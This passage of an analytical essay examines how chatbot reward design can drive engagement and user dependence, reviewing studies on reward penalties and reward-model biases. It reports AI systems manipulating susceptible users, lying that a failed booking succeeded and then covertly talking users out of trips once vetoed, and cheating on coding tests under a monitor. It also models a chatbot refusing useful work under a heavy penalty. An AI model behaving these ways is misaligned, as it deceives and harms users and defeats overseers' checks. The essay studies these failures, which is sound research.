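Dependence is higher with either penalty than with none, even though minutes fall to zero. A company that tracked only minutes would miss this and count the result as a complete success. At a weight of −1, the loss of flattery lowers dependence by 0.58, but the extra hand-holding raises it by 0.65. Weights below −1 have no further effect because flattery is already at zero, so no penalty on minutes brings dependence below 3.46. A positive weight would bring it lower because flattery would displace hand-holding, but flattery would displace help too.

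Users do benefit from the penalty, since help rises from 0.58 to 0.71. How much they value being able to manage alone determines whether that makes up for the extra dependence.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that hand-holding is 5 times as harmful as flattery. If the two were equally harmful, so that dependence = v + u, dependence would fall from 1.15 to 1.00 and then to 0.71 down the table, as the company hoped. A weight of −1 increases dependence only if hand-holding is more than about 4.4 times as harmful as flattery, while a very slight penalty increases it if the ratio is above 2. No study seems to have measured this ratio for any real chatbot.

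Like the multitask models of pay, the example also assumes that effort is limited. If a chatbot could add hand-holding without giving up any flattery, a penalty on flattery would leave the hand-holding unchanged.

The obvious fix is to penalise hand-holding too. With a weight of −1 on both u and v, all the effort goes into help and dependence drops to zero. But the company must think of hand-holding in advance and be able to detect it.

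### Hearts and goodbyes

A chatbot that Meta tested on real users appealed to them more but retained them less well, even though its training did not penalise engagement. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction, the heart that a user can attach to a reply. They then assigned users to the versions at random.

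Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and by 28% with the higher one. The chatbot became more cheerful, and with either weight it asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the higher weight it sometimes closed conversations for no reason, repeatedly saying goodbye to users who were still typing. Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so training had rewarded farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

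A company that counted follow-up questions would think this chatbot doesn't try to keep people talking, but the largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues had also chosen hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. New users who gave hearts to a share of first-day replies that was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A penalty on messages per conversation might well have favoured the version with the most emotional appeal.

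Han and colleagues did not report how long people talked to the chatbot or whether they came to depend on it, so the test doesn't show that dependence rose. It does support the idea of a shared limit, because helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the lower weight on hearts and by 16% with the higher one. The researchers attribute this to a fixed optimisation budget, in which pressure towards one goal leaves less for the others.

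### When the feedback comes from people who are easily led

Substitution shows up more clearly in an experiment on models far weaker than today's. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

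In one setting, users described a problem such as gambling or smoking, as they might to a therapist, and some gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage them and give proper advice to the rest. The background notes it received described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, so it learned to exploit the people who already relied on it most. It learned the harmful behaviour even faster in a variant where the only clue was that susceptible users preferred red to blue.

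A company that looked at averages could easily miss this. If the susceptible 2% of users each spent an extra hour a day with the chatbot, average use would rise by 1.2 minutes a day. Testing the model may not reveal the problem either. In Williams and colleagues' study, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on two tests for sycophancy and one for toxicity.

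A penalty inside the reward would avoid this dilution because it would apply to each harmful conversation separately. It would still have to outweigh the high ratings given by the users in those conversations.

Among other remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which could falsely reassure a developer.

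They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations so that these could not serve as good examples. For the veto, they tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Another version added the vetoed conversations to the bad examples, so that training pushed the model away from them. This "negative training" is the closest of the remedies to a penalty. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was consistently the best, and the benefits of the five-point scale and negative training did not add up when the two were combined.

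In the booking task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket or a table, and the booking system always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. With the veto in place, the chatbot stopped lying and instead began to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

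This was arguably the worse outcome, because a traveller with a false booking finds out at the airport, if not sooner, while someone a chatbot has talked out of a trip may never learn there was an error. The vetoing model didn't catch it, even though it could see the error message and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

A more accurate judge would catch more of this, but perhaps not all of it. In the therapy and political settings, the veto removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that remained.

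Williams and colleagues tested models of up to 27 billion parameters on simulated users, which they designed to be unusually ready to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that filtering out a behaviour can produce a subtler substitute, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen with real users and current models.

### Penalties that change during training

If a system's behaviour shifts to something a penalty doesn't cover, a developer can try to update the penalty to cover it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026), does this with a method called Dynalize. Most of them work at the health company Sword Health, and one of their two tasks was counselling.

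They start with a reward model and subtract penalties from its score. The training reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = RM(x, y) − λ·Σ hj(x, y)

RM is the reward model's score. Each hj is 1 if the response shows the bad habit that penalty j describes and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is 0.5. A response with three bad habits therefore loses 1.5 points.

The list of penalties changes during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits in those the reward model scores highly. It can add at most one habit to the list each time, such as asking several questions in a single reply. A smaller model then checks every new response against the whole list. A habit's penalty is removed when none of the sampled responses shows that habit any longer.

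Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, with and without penalties. In the counselling task, the model writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements. In the story task, the model writes short stories, and the reward model was trained on readers' preferences. The researchers tested the trained models on separate benchmarks. For counselling, a language model plays the patient for ten turns and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. For stories, a language model's ratings give a score out of 100.

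| Training | Counselling, best score | Counselling, after 200 steps | Stories, best score | Stories, after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the models scored slightly lower on the reward model and higher on both benchmarks.

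The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, so its scores might have favoured the penalised versions. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and the penalised versions came out ahead by at least as much. However, much of the improvement was in style. Over the last quarter of training, the penalties raised the average score for natural, unformulaic replies by 1.14 points and the average score for clinical accuracy by 0.19.

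Bad habits continued to appear during training on counselling, which produced 20 penalties, the last at step 187. Several seem to target the same habit. A penalty on unrequested explanations of how a technique works was added at step 25, and similar ones followed at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177. Training may have kept producing wordings that the existing descriptions didn't cover, or the model writing the penalties may have repeated what was already on the list.

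In the story task, a penalty on excessive length was added at step 25 and again at step 45, so it must have dropped out in between. A company that removed its penalty on minutes of use because minutes had fallen might also have to bring it back.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model. They paired good replies that triggered no penalty with penalised replies to the same prompts, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the roughly 30,000 from which the reward model had first learned. When they trained a new counselling model on the corrected scores alone, its benchmark results again rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. This time, training exploited mostly different habits.

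This is the best evidence so far that penalties can work and that a fixed list of them is not enough. The evidence for the second claim is less direct, because a reward model trained on examples of bad habits is not the same as a rule against each habit. A cleaner test would start a new run with all 20 penalties and add no more.

Longer conversations did not solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues also trained on exchanges of up to four replies, with a simulated patient answering each one. The reward model could then detect when the chatbot repeated itself, but the benchmark score still fell unless the researchers added penalties.

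None of the 20 counselling penalties concerns dependence. The method looks for flaws that a judge can recognise in one reply, given the conversation so far. A man who consults his chatbot before every small decision gets ten polite and sensible replies a day, and each may be fine, but his dependence only shows over weeks. The method also can't penalise a habit until it has appeared in the model's responses, and the company has usually released the model by the time dependence appears in people.

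### How large a penalty should be

A penalty that is too small may do almost nothing. In *hacktrace* (2026), researchers trained a model on programming problems where it could cheat to pass the visible tests. The model earned 1 point for passing and lost λ times a monitor's cheating score, which ran from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, 82–91% of its passes were cheats. At λ = 0.5, 81% still were. The share fell to 30–39% at λ = 1, and to 1–5% at λ = 2 or 10.

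This is mostly because a cheat that the monitor fully detects earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure earns nothing. If λ is 0.5, the detected cheat still earns half a point more than the honest failure. It earns less only when λ is above 1.

The very large penalty did no obvious damage, and honest passes became more common at both 2 and 10. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly found that a flat penalty on detected cheating suppressed it while the model's real performance kept improving. In both cases an honest solution incurs no penalty as long as the monitor recognises it as honest, so a company can make the penalty as harsh as it likes.

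A penalty on minutes is different, because help takes time too. Suppose a chatbot receives three kinds of request. Users rate a refusal at −1, and the company subtracts k points for each minute:

| Response | Rating | Minutes | Score if k = 0.1 | Score if k = 0.2 | Score if k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with a long translation | 4 | 30 | 1 | −2 | −17 |
| Explaining a statistics problem | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
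| Reassuring someone about a small decision | 2 | 0.4 | 1.96 | 1.92 | 1.72 |
| Refusing | −1 | 0.4 | −1.04 | −1.08 | −1.28 |

With k at 0.2, the chatbot scores higher by refusing the translation, although users value it most. At 0.7, it also scores higher by refusing the statistics student. Refusing reassurance never raises its score, however large the penalty, because refusing takes just as long as reassuring.

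The chatbot would probably cut its answers short before it refused outright. It might translate one page and stop, or give the student the answer in a single line.

Penalising the harmful behaviour itself avoids some of this. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a mathematics tutor with a penalty for giving answers away, which comes about as close as any experiment to penalising a behaviour that makes people dependent. The tutor talked with a simulated student, and the reward was

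r = solved − λ·(1 − accepted)

"Solved" is the share of the student's attempts after the conversation that were correct. "Accepted" is 1 if every judging model found that the tutor was helpful without giving away the solution, and 0 otherwise.

| Version of the tutor | Conversations that give away the solution | Rise in problems solved (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 |
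| λ = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| λ = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
| λ = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |
| Any rejected conversation scores −1 | 5.3% | 12.6 |

With a zero weight, training made giving answers away three times as common. Nothing in the reward favoured it, but it was the quickest way to get problems solved. A penalty of 0.5 brought it slightly below its starting level and kept most of the gain in problems solved. Larger penalties reduced it further but lost more of that gain. The harshest version in the table, which gave no credit for solved problems unless the judges accepted the whole conversation, kept only about a third of the gain.

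The true loss of learning is probably smaller than these figures. The simulated student answered with the conversation still in view, so it could copy a solution the tutor had given away. Some of the gain that disappeared came from copying rather than learning. To separate the two, researchers would have to test real students later without the tutor.

Answers also leaked in more conversations when λ was 1 (18.4%) than when it was 0.75 (10.6%). That would not happen if training always found the best available tutor, so at least one of these runs presumably fell short of it. Measurement noise could explain part of the difference.

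People can also react badly to a chatbot that avoids closeness. Kirk and colleagues' trial included models they had steered towards coldness to different degrees, though not with a reward penalty. Participants found the colder models about as helpful as the warmer ones, which suggests that a chatbot can be less warm without being less helpful. But among people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other models.

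The trial also found that attachment was highest with a moderately warm model, at 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and lower at maximum warmth. So if a company made an extremely warm chatbot only moderately warm, its users might become more attached to it. But Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.3, and reducing warmth from there should lower attachment.

### Penalties on engagement itself

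Very few experiments have put a penalty on engagement into a chatbot's reward. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did penalise the length of conversations. They wanted a model that asks useful questions early, so that people reach what they want sooner. Their reward for a whole conversation was

R = task success − min(λ·tokens, 1) + interactivity

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model handles, and the formula counts those the user reads and writes. Interactivity is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the conversation was. During training, a language model simulated the user, and the reward for each reply depended on how the conversation was likely to continue.

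Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write documents with the help of either this model or an ordinary one. Those who used the new model spent 10.4% less time and were 17.6% more satisfied. Encouragingly, this shows that training with a negative weight on length can produce a chatbot that people like better. But the training changed several things at once, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

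The result also provides little evidence about dependence, which Wu and colleagues did not measure. Their participants had a document to finish and good reason to stop when it was done, whereas someone who talks to a chatbot because they are lonely has no such finishing point. People who spend less time on each document might also come back to the tool more often because it works quickly, and so work on more documents.

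The reward has two features that would matter if a company used it for companionship. It increases with interactivity, which is close to engagement, and decreases with length. It also caps the length penalty at 1. The cap keeps the penalty from outweighing task success, which is sensible given what happens to the translator when a penalty is too large. But if λ were 0.2 per thousand tokens, the penalty would stop growing at 5,000 tokens, and the chatbot would receive the same penalty for a conversation that ended there as for one that lasted all night, which is the kind that worries people most.

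As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have penalised return visits or user dependence in a chatbot's reward. Return visits are awkward to include because they happen hours or days after the reply being rewarded, and simulated users have no next day on which to return. Work that rewards engagement is easier to find. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) describes a method for choosing replies that make users write more, as a stand-in for engagement, and notes that longer conversations earn more for companies that charge by the token.

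Some proposed penalties target dependence more closely. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) suggests a "sycophancy penalty" for chatbots that young people use. A program would compare the emotional tone of the chatbot's reply with that of the user's message, on a scale where 1 means identical. If the score exceeded 0.3, the reward would fall by 0.1 times the excess. Even a perfect match would lower the reward by only 0.07 points, which is very little if users give sympathetic replies ratings similar to those in the examples above. The paper describes these numbers as a theoretical baseline. A chatbot could also avoid the penalty by flattering people in a flat tone, so this proposal is open to substitution as well.

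A developer who wanted to penalise a chatbot for encouraging dependence could start from the benchmark *CoMPASS* (November 2026). In one of its scripts, a simulated user at first asks the chatbot what to do about minor matters, rather than what the options are. Later the user tells the chatbot that it gives better guidance than the people around them, and asks it to confirm that relying on it is reasonable. By the end, the user has trouble deciding anything without it.

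A judge could score how far the chatbot encourages dependence, and training could subtract that score from the reward, much as Baldo and colleagues subtract theirs. Because the penalty would cover a whole conversation, it could catch some habits that look harmless in a single reply. But the script sets how dependent the simulated user becomes, so a good score would show only that the chatbot had not encouraged dependence in that conversation. A developer would still have to follow real people to find out whether they became less dependent.

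## When the objective is learned

A company can only require the weight on engagement to be zero or negative if engagement has a weight. In a formula that a company writes by hand, every term has one. But much of a chatbot's training reward comes from a reward model, which takes in a conversation and outputs a single score. Nobody writes down the terms that produce that score, and engagement is unlikely to be one of them.

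### Why there is no engagement weight to find

Developers usually make a reward model out of a language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes. The network converts the conversation into a long list of numbers, its hidden features, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

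r = w1·z1 + w2·z2 + ... + wn·zn

In a model with 8 billion parameters, n may be about 4,000. Training adjusts the whole network so that differences in score match people's choices. If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that people will prefer each one half of the time. If one response scores a point higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%.

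An inspector could read all 4,000 weights in the last layer but would learn little from them. The features have no names, a single feature often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept can involve many features. The signs of the weights are also arbitrary. If the earlier layers multiply a feature by −1 and the last layer multiplies that feature's weight by −1, every score stays the same. So a developer could make all the final weights zero or negative in a reward model that strongly favours flattery, without changing any of its scores.

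*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of such biases, gives an example of a flattering reply. A chatbot asked about the health benefits of exercise begins, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" A reward model could favour this reply for its praise, agreement, exclamation mark or use of "you", and probably for some mixture of these.

A preference for closing questions, which can prolong a chat, is even harder to reduce to one number. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), 50 people compared direct answers with replies that asked the user a question. They preferred the direct answers most often, but were more receptive to questions when the user wanted advice about a dilemma or help with creative work or research. A reward model trained on such choices might raise a reply's score for a closing question in a conversation about a break-up and lower it in one about tyre pressure.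 People are presumably also more likely to come to depend on a chatbot when they discuss personal dilemmas with it.

### Deleting a feature that others predict

Suppose an inspector did find a feature, q, that measures how strongly a reply invites the user to keep talking. People's ratings rise by one point for each unit of q, and the reward model has learned this. The company deletes q and retrains the reward model on the same ratings.

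The model still has n other features that give weak clues to q, such as a mention of tomorrow or a hint at something left unsaid. Each clue equals q plus random noise with twice the standard deviation of q, so its correlation with q is only 0.45. The best prediction of the ratings gives each clue a weight of 1/(n + 4). A reply with one more unit of q has, on average, one more unit of every clue, so its score rises by an average of n/(n + 4).

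| Remaining clues (n) | Weight on each clue | Reward for one unit of q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| 396 | 0.0025 | 0.99 |

With 396 weak clues, deleting q removes only 1% of the reward for it. An inspector would see hundreds of tiny weights, none of which looks worth questioning.

Deleting q without retraining would have worked in this example, because the original model could rely on q alone. It would fail if the model had already spread its preference over many features, as a large network easily can.

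Lenders and employers face the same problem when they try to make decisions fair by removing a protected attribute. A lender can delete applicants' ethnicity from its data and still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes and surnames. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, warn of this kind of indirect discrimination and say their own method is completely effective only if developers identify and constrain all the relevant features. A lender that has recorded ethnicity can keep it out of the model and still use it afterwards to compare how each group fared. A chatbot company can compare minutes of use in this way, but it usually has no record of who became dependent.

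### Forcing the score never to rise with an input

The method that Wang and Gupta propose, a monotonic shape constraint, is the nearest equivalent of a sign constraint for a learned model. The developer chooses an input z, and training must keep the model f to this rule, whatever the other inputs x are:

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every δ > 0

Reversing the inequality gives a score that never rises with z. In a weighted sum, this means the weight on z must be zero or negative. A learned model's score can vary with z along a curve of almost any shape, and the constraint only stops that curve from rising.

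Wang and Gupta's models add up one curve for each input. Each curve consists of straight lines between 20 points, and training keeps the points of a constrained curve in order. They tested this on records of 27,234 law students, using university grades and admission test scores to predict who would pass the bar exam. An ordinary neural network sometimes gave students with better grades a lower rating. Among students with a test score of 15, for example, it rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. Constraining both inputs prevented this and did not reduce accuracy (94.97% on new students, against 94.89% for the same kind of model without constraints).

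They also predicted defaults among 30,000 credit card users in Taiwan. The unconstrained model rated people five or six months behind on their bills as safer than people two or three months behind, because it had only 122 examples of people at least three months late and those were noisy. Accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86% when six of the 24 inputs were constrained, a drop Wang and Gupta attributed to chance.

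The guarantee is strong in one way, since it holds for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. But it holds only while all the other inputs stay the same. Suppose that a reward model receives a forecast of how long each reply will keep the user talking, and that its score may never rise with that forecast:

| | Score at 5 minutes | Score at 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
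| Plain reply | 2 | 1 |
| Warm reply | 6 | 5 |

In both rows, more minutes mean a lower score, as the constraint requires. Suppose 80% of warm replies lead to ten minutes of talk and 80% of plain replies lead to five. Warm replies then average nine minutes and a score of 5.2, while plain ones average six minutes and a score of 1.8. Training will make the chatbot warmer, and people will talk to it for longer.

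Wang and Gupta prove that averages can go against the constraint in this way, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. They also prove a limit on this effect when scores are never negative. If warm and plain replies are equally common, ten-minute replies in this example score 4.2 on average and five-minute replies 2.8, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio can't exceed 4, because warm replies make up 80% of the ten-minute group and 20% of the five-minute group. The limit gives some protection, but it loosens as warmth and minutes become more closely linked.

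The constraint also needs an input that can go up or down. Wang and Gupta note that the method doesn't apply directly to photos or voice signals, and it doesn't apply directly to the text of a conversation either. A company would have to add forecast minutes as a separate input, as in the example, and the part of the model that reads the text could still favour whatever keeps people talking.

### Splitting off length and discarding it

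Researchers have put the most work into removing reward models' bias toward long responses. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so reward models learn to score them higher, and chatbots then pad their replies. Length is convenient to study because a program can count it exactly. The same is true of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also measures by counting.

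*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two scoring heads, one meant to score quality and the other length. Each head is a separate set of weights on the same hidden features. The heads are trained so that the sum of their scores predicts people's choices. Training also pushes the length score to track the number of tokens in a response as closely as possible, and penalizes any correlation between the quality score and that number. A further penalty keeps the two sets of weights at right angles, so that the heads don't use the same combination of features. The developers then discard the length head and train the chatbot on the quality score alone.

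The researchers trained this reward model on 22,065 comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot. The rank correlation between score and response length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students also preferred the chatbots trained with ODIN to ones trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, whose responses were of similar average length.

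Splitting the test comparisons by length gives a less tidy result:

| Reward model | Correct when people preferred the longer response | Correct when people preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People had preferred the longer response in 66% of the test comparisons. The figures therefore imply that the ordinary model chose the longer response about 78% of the time and the corrected one about 73%. The corrected model's rate is compatible with a near-zero correlation between score and length, because the training measured that correlation across a mixed batch of responses to different prompts. Scores can be unrelated to length across the batch and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

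So the method guarantees nothing beyond what its developers can measure. It pushes one correlation towards zero on the training data, and they have to check whether the result carries over to new responses.

The method also needs a label for whatever it removes. *ODIN* assumes that developers can supply a measurement for every head except one, since otherwise training wouldn't determine which head holds what. A company could build a head for expected minutes of use and discard it. To do the same for dependence, it would need to know how much each reply in its training data had contributed to someone's dependence.

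### Weights that can only be positive

A more recent method tries to weaken unwanted preferences that nobody has named. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the usual final layer with 1,024 factors that the model discovers during training:

r = θ1·Φ1 + θ2·Φ2 + ... + θ1024·Φ1024

Each θ is how strongly a response shows a factor, and each Φ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all responses. Neither can be negative. Training pushes most θ and Φ values towards zero, so each response shows only a few factors and only some factors count. The method is Bayesian, so it estimates a range of plausible values for each θ and Φ instead of a single one. It is meant to take weight away from features that only sometimes go along with quality, such as length.

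Duan and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 40,000 comparisons. They tested it on responses from a benchmark in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model, although the researchers had given the training process no information about length. Accuracy on new comparisons from the original source rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. They also used a larger version of the model to train a chatbot. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the trained and untrained chatbots, and preferred the trained one 51% of the time and the untrained one 31% of the time.

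A reward model in which every weight has a known sign sounds like exactly what an inspector would want. But the signs belong to factors that the model finds for itself, and people have to work out afterwards what those mean. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to interpret some of the factors from the responses that showed them most strongly:

| GPT-5's interpretation, in short | Weight |
|---|---|
| Misplaced refusals and other poor handling of safety | 0.0302 |
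| Very short replies, including refusals | 0.0293 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.0289 |

The factor in the top row appeared most strongly in a response that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor has a positive weight, slightly larger than the weight on clear instructions. In their prompt to GPT-5, Duan and colleagues warned that neither the sign nor the size of a weight is enough to tell whether a factor is good or bad. A useless refusal can still get a low total score because it shows little of the other factors.

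The method guarantees that no factor lowers the score in the last layer. This is close to the opposite of a penalty on engagement, and it doesn't limit what the model can prefer. A positive weight on "wraps things up" can favor short conversations, and a positive weight on "invites a reply" can favor long ones. The earlier layers, which determine how strongly a response shows each factor, can still combine features in any way.

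A company that found an "invites a reply" factor could set its weight to zero, but would have to find the factor again after every retraining. The factors for safety refusals were numbers 343 and 433 in the main experiment and 205, 823 and 917 in another run, and some other kinds of factor didn't appear in every run. The method is meant to suppress misleading features, not to control a named one, so this isn't a fault in it. Duan and colleagues leave the method's use in longer conversations to future work.

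### How far the comparison with length goes

Even corrections for length bias often go wrong. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each model compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer, in both a short version (about 171 words) and a padded one (about 477). A model without length bias would choose the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer models, trained on data their developers had chosen to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

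The developers overcorrected even though they knew the direction of the bias and could measure length perfectly. But Fein and colleagues could easily detect the mistake by lengthening some correct answers and checking the scores.

Their own correction works inside the reward model. They averaged the hidden features of long answers and of short answers, took the difference as a direction p (scaled to length 1), and removed that direction from the features h of every response:

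h′ = h − (p·h)p

This greatly reduced the bias for or against long answers without lowering accuracy. It also worked for the models' bias against answers that admit uncertainty and for biases about the order of answers. It did not work reliably for sycophancy, which Fein and colleagues think depends on context in ways that a single direction can't capture. That is discouraging, because habits that make people dependent probably have more in common with sycophancy than with a bias about length.

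Removing one preference can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot on a reward model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, average response length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the chatbot's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a company that tested only those would have missed the drop. Part of the reason may be that hedging makes responses longer, and reward models tend to score it lower even without a length penalty.

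Shorter replies can also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length, or on the minutes people spend reading, could therefore favour replies that take the person's side. But the penalty made no significant difference to sycophancy in the training experiment.

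Whether a side effect like this occurs depends partly on the chatbot that the company starts with. In a simplified model with a linear reward, Lamparth and colleagues show that removing the reward for length changes the average level of another trait by

−ρ·a/β

Here a is the weight the reward model put on length before the correction, and β is how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting version. ρ is the correlation between length and the other trait in the starting chatbot's replies, with both measured in standard deviations. Suppose two companies use the same reward model, with a = 0.5 and β = 1, and the other trait is clinginess. The correction reduces clinginess by 0.2 standard deviations at the company whose chatbot tends to cling in its longer replies (ρ = 0.4), but increases it by the same amount at the company whose chatbot tends to cling in its shorter ones (ρ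 = −0.4).

Both companies would get identical results if they tested the corrected reward model on the same fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true value of every response in the set. To tell them apart, a company has to train a chatbot on the corrected reward and measure the true quality of its replies and any other traits that might have shifted. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, including ODIN, and none reported everything this requires.

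For length, that check takes a few training runs, some word counts and some accuracy tests. For dependence, each check would take weeks and need real users, and the results would be much harder to trace to particular replies. The lengths of both replies were known in each of the 22,065 comparisons used for ODIN. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people had about 40,000 conversations but reported their separation distress at most once a week. This produced around 8,000 scores, each covering about five conversations, without showing which replies mattered. Such scores are enough to compare two styles of chatbot, but training a reward model requires knowing which of two particular replies is worse.

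The right correction is also less clear for engagement than for length. Padding shouldn't change whether a correct answer scores above a wrong one, so developers know what to aim for with length. A closing question such as "What would you do if you had to choose now?" keeps someone talking, but it may also help them decide for themselves.

Even with better data about individual replies, a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. If someone asks a chatbot whether to take the earlier train, "Yes, take the 8:15" is a good answer, but it is probably a worse one for someone who consults the chatbot before every decision. If the reward model's input is only that exchange, it can't score the two cases differently, whatever the company does to its features or weights. The input would also have to include the user's history with the chatbot, and the people whose judgements the model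 is trained on would need to see that history too.

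## Dependence as a route to later reward

The fifth premise is that dependence brings no later reward. If that is false, a chatbot has an instrumental incentive to make people dependent, even when engagement has zero weight.

### Tracing the route

Everitt, Carey and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to look for such incentives in *Agent Incentives* (2021). Each diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its reward and the other variables that matter, with arrows from causes to effects. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it could change its reward by influencing that variable alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when arrows lead from the decision to the variable and on to the reward.

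One example is a feed that earns reward for clicks. Posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the feed may earn more reward by changing those opinions. For instance, posts that stir up strong emotions might make a user's clicks easier to predict.

For a chatbot trained on ratings from several sessions, the main chains of arrows are:

- reply → rating now
- reply → dependence → later ratings
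- reply → dependence → minutes of use

With a zero weight on minutes of use, dependence can no longer affect the reward through minutes, but it can still do so through later ratings. With a negative weight, dependence can affect the reward through both, and the two effects may be in opposite directions.

The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't show how strong one incentive is compared with another. It also doesn't cover side effects, such as the dependence a chatbot could cause without gaining anything from it.

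Dependence could also lower later ratings. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some people came to want the AI more while liking it less. If ratings reflect how much users like the AI, dependent users may give lower ratings, and training would then steer the AI away from making people dependent.

Even so, a process that adds up ratings could reward dependence, because dependent people come back more often. Five sessions rated 4 add up to 20, while ten sessions rated 3.5 add up to 35. The sum rewards return visits even though no term counts them. A company can avoid this by averaging the ratings.

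### A two-session example

Suppose that in one session a chatbot creates an amount of dependence d, perhaps by settling the user's doubts instead of helping with them. This costs d²/2 in ratings now, because the reply is less useful. It adds βd to the rating of the next session, and training multiplies that later rating by a discount factor γ. The company also puts a weight w on an engagement measure that happens to equal d. The part of the objective that depends on d is

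−d²/2 + γβd + wd

A little more dependence costs d and brings in γβ + w, so the best choice is

d = max(0, γβ + w)

If β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the chatbot creates 0.45 units of dependence when the weight on engagement is zero. It would create the same amount if training ignored the next session and the company gave engagement a weight of +0.45, even though someone inspecting the formula would see a weight of zero. A weight of −0.2 reduces dependence to 0.25, and only a weight of −0.45 or below removes the incentive.

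Habits usually last longer than one session. If 80% of the dependence persists from each session to the next, the later ratings are worth

γβd·(1 + 0.8γ + (0.8γ)² + ...) = γβd/(1 − 0.8γ)

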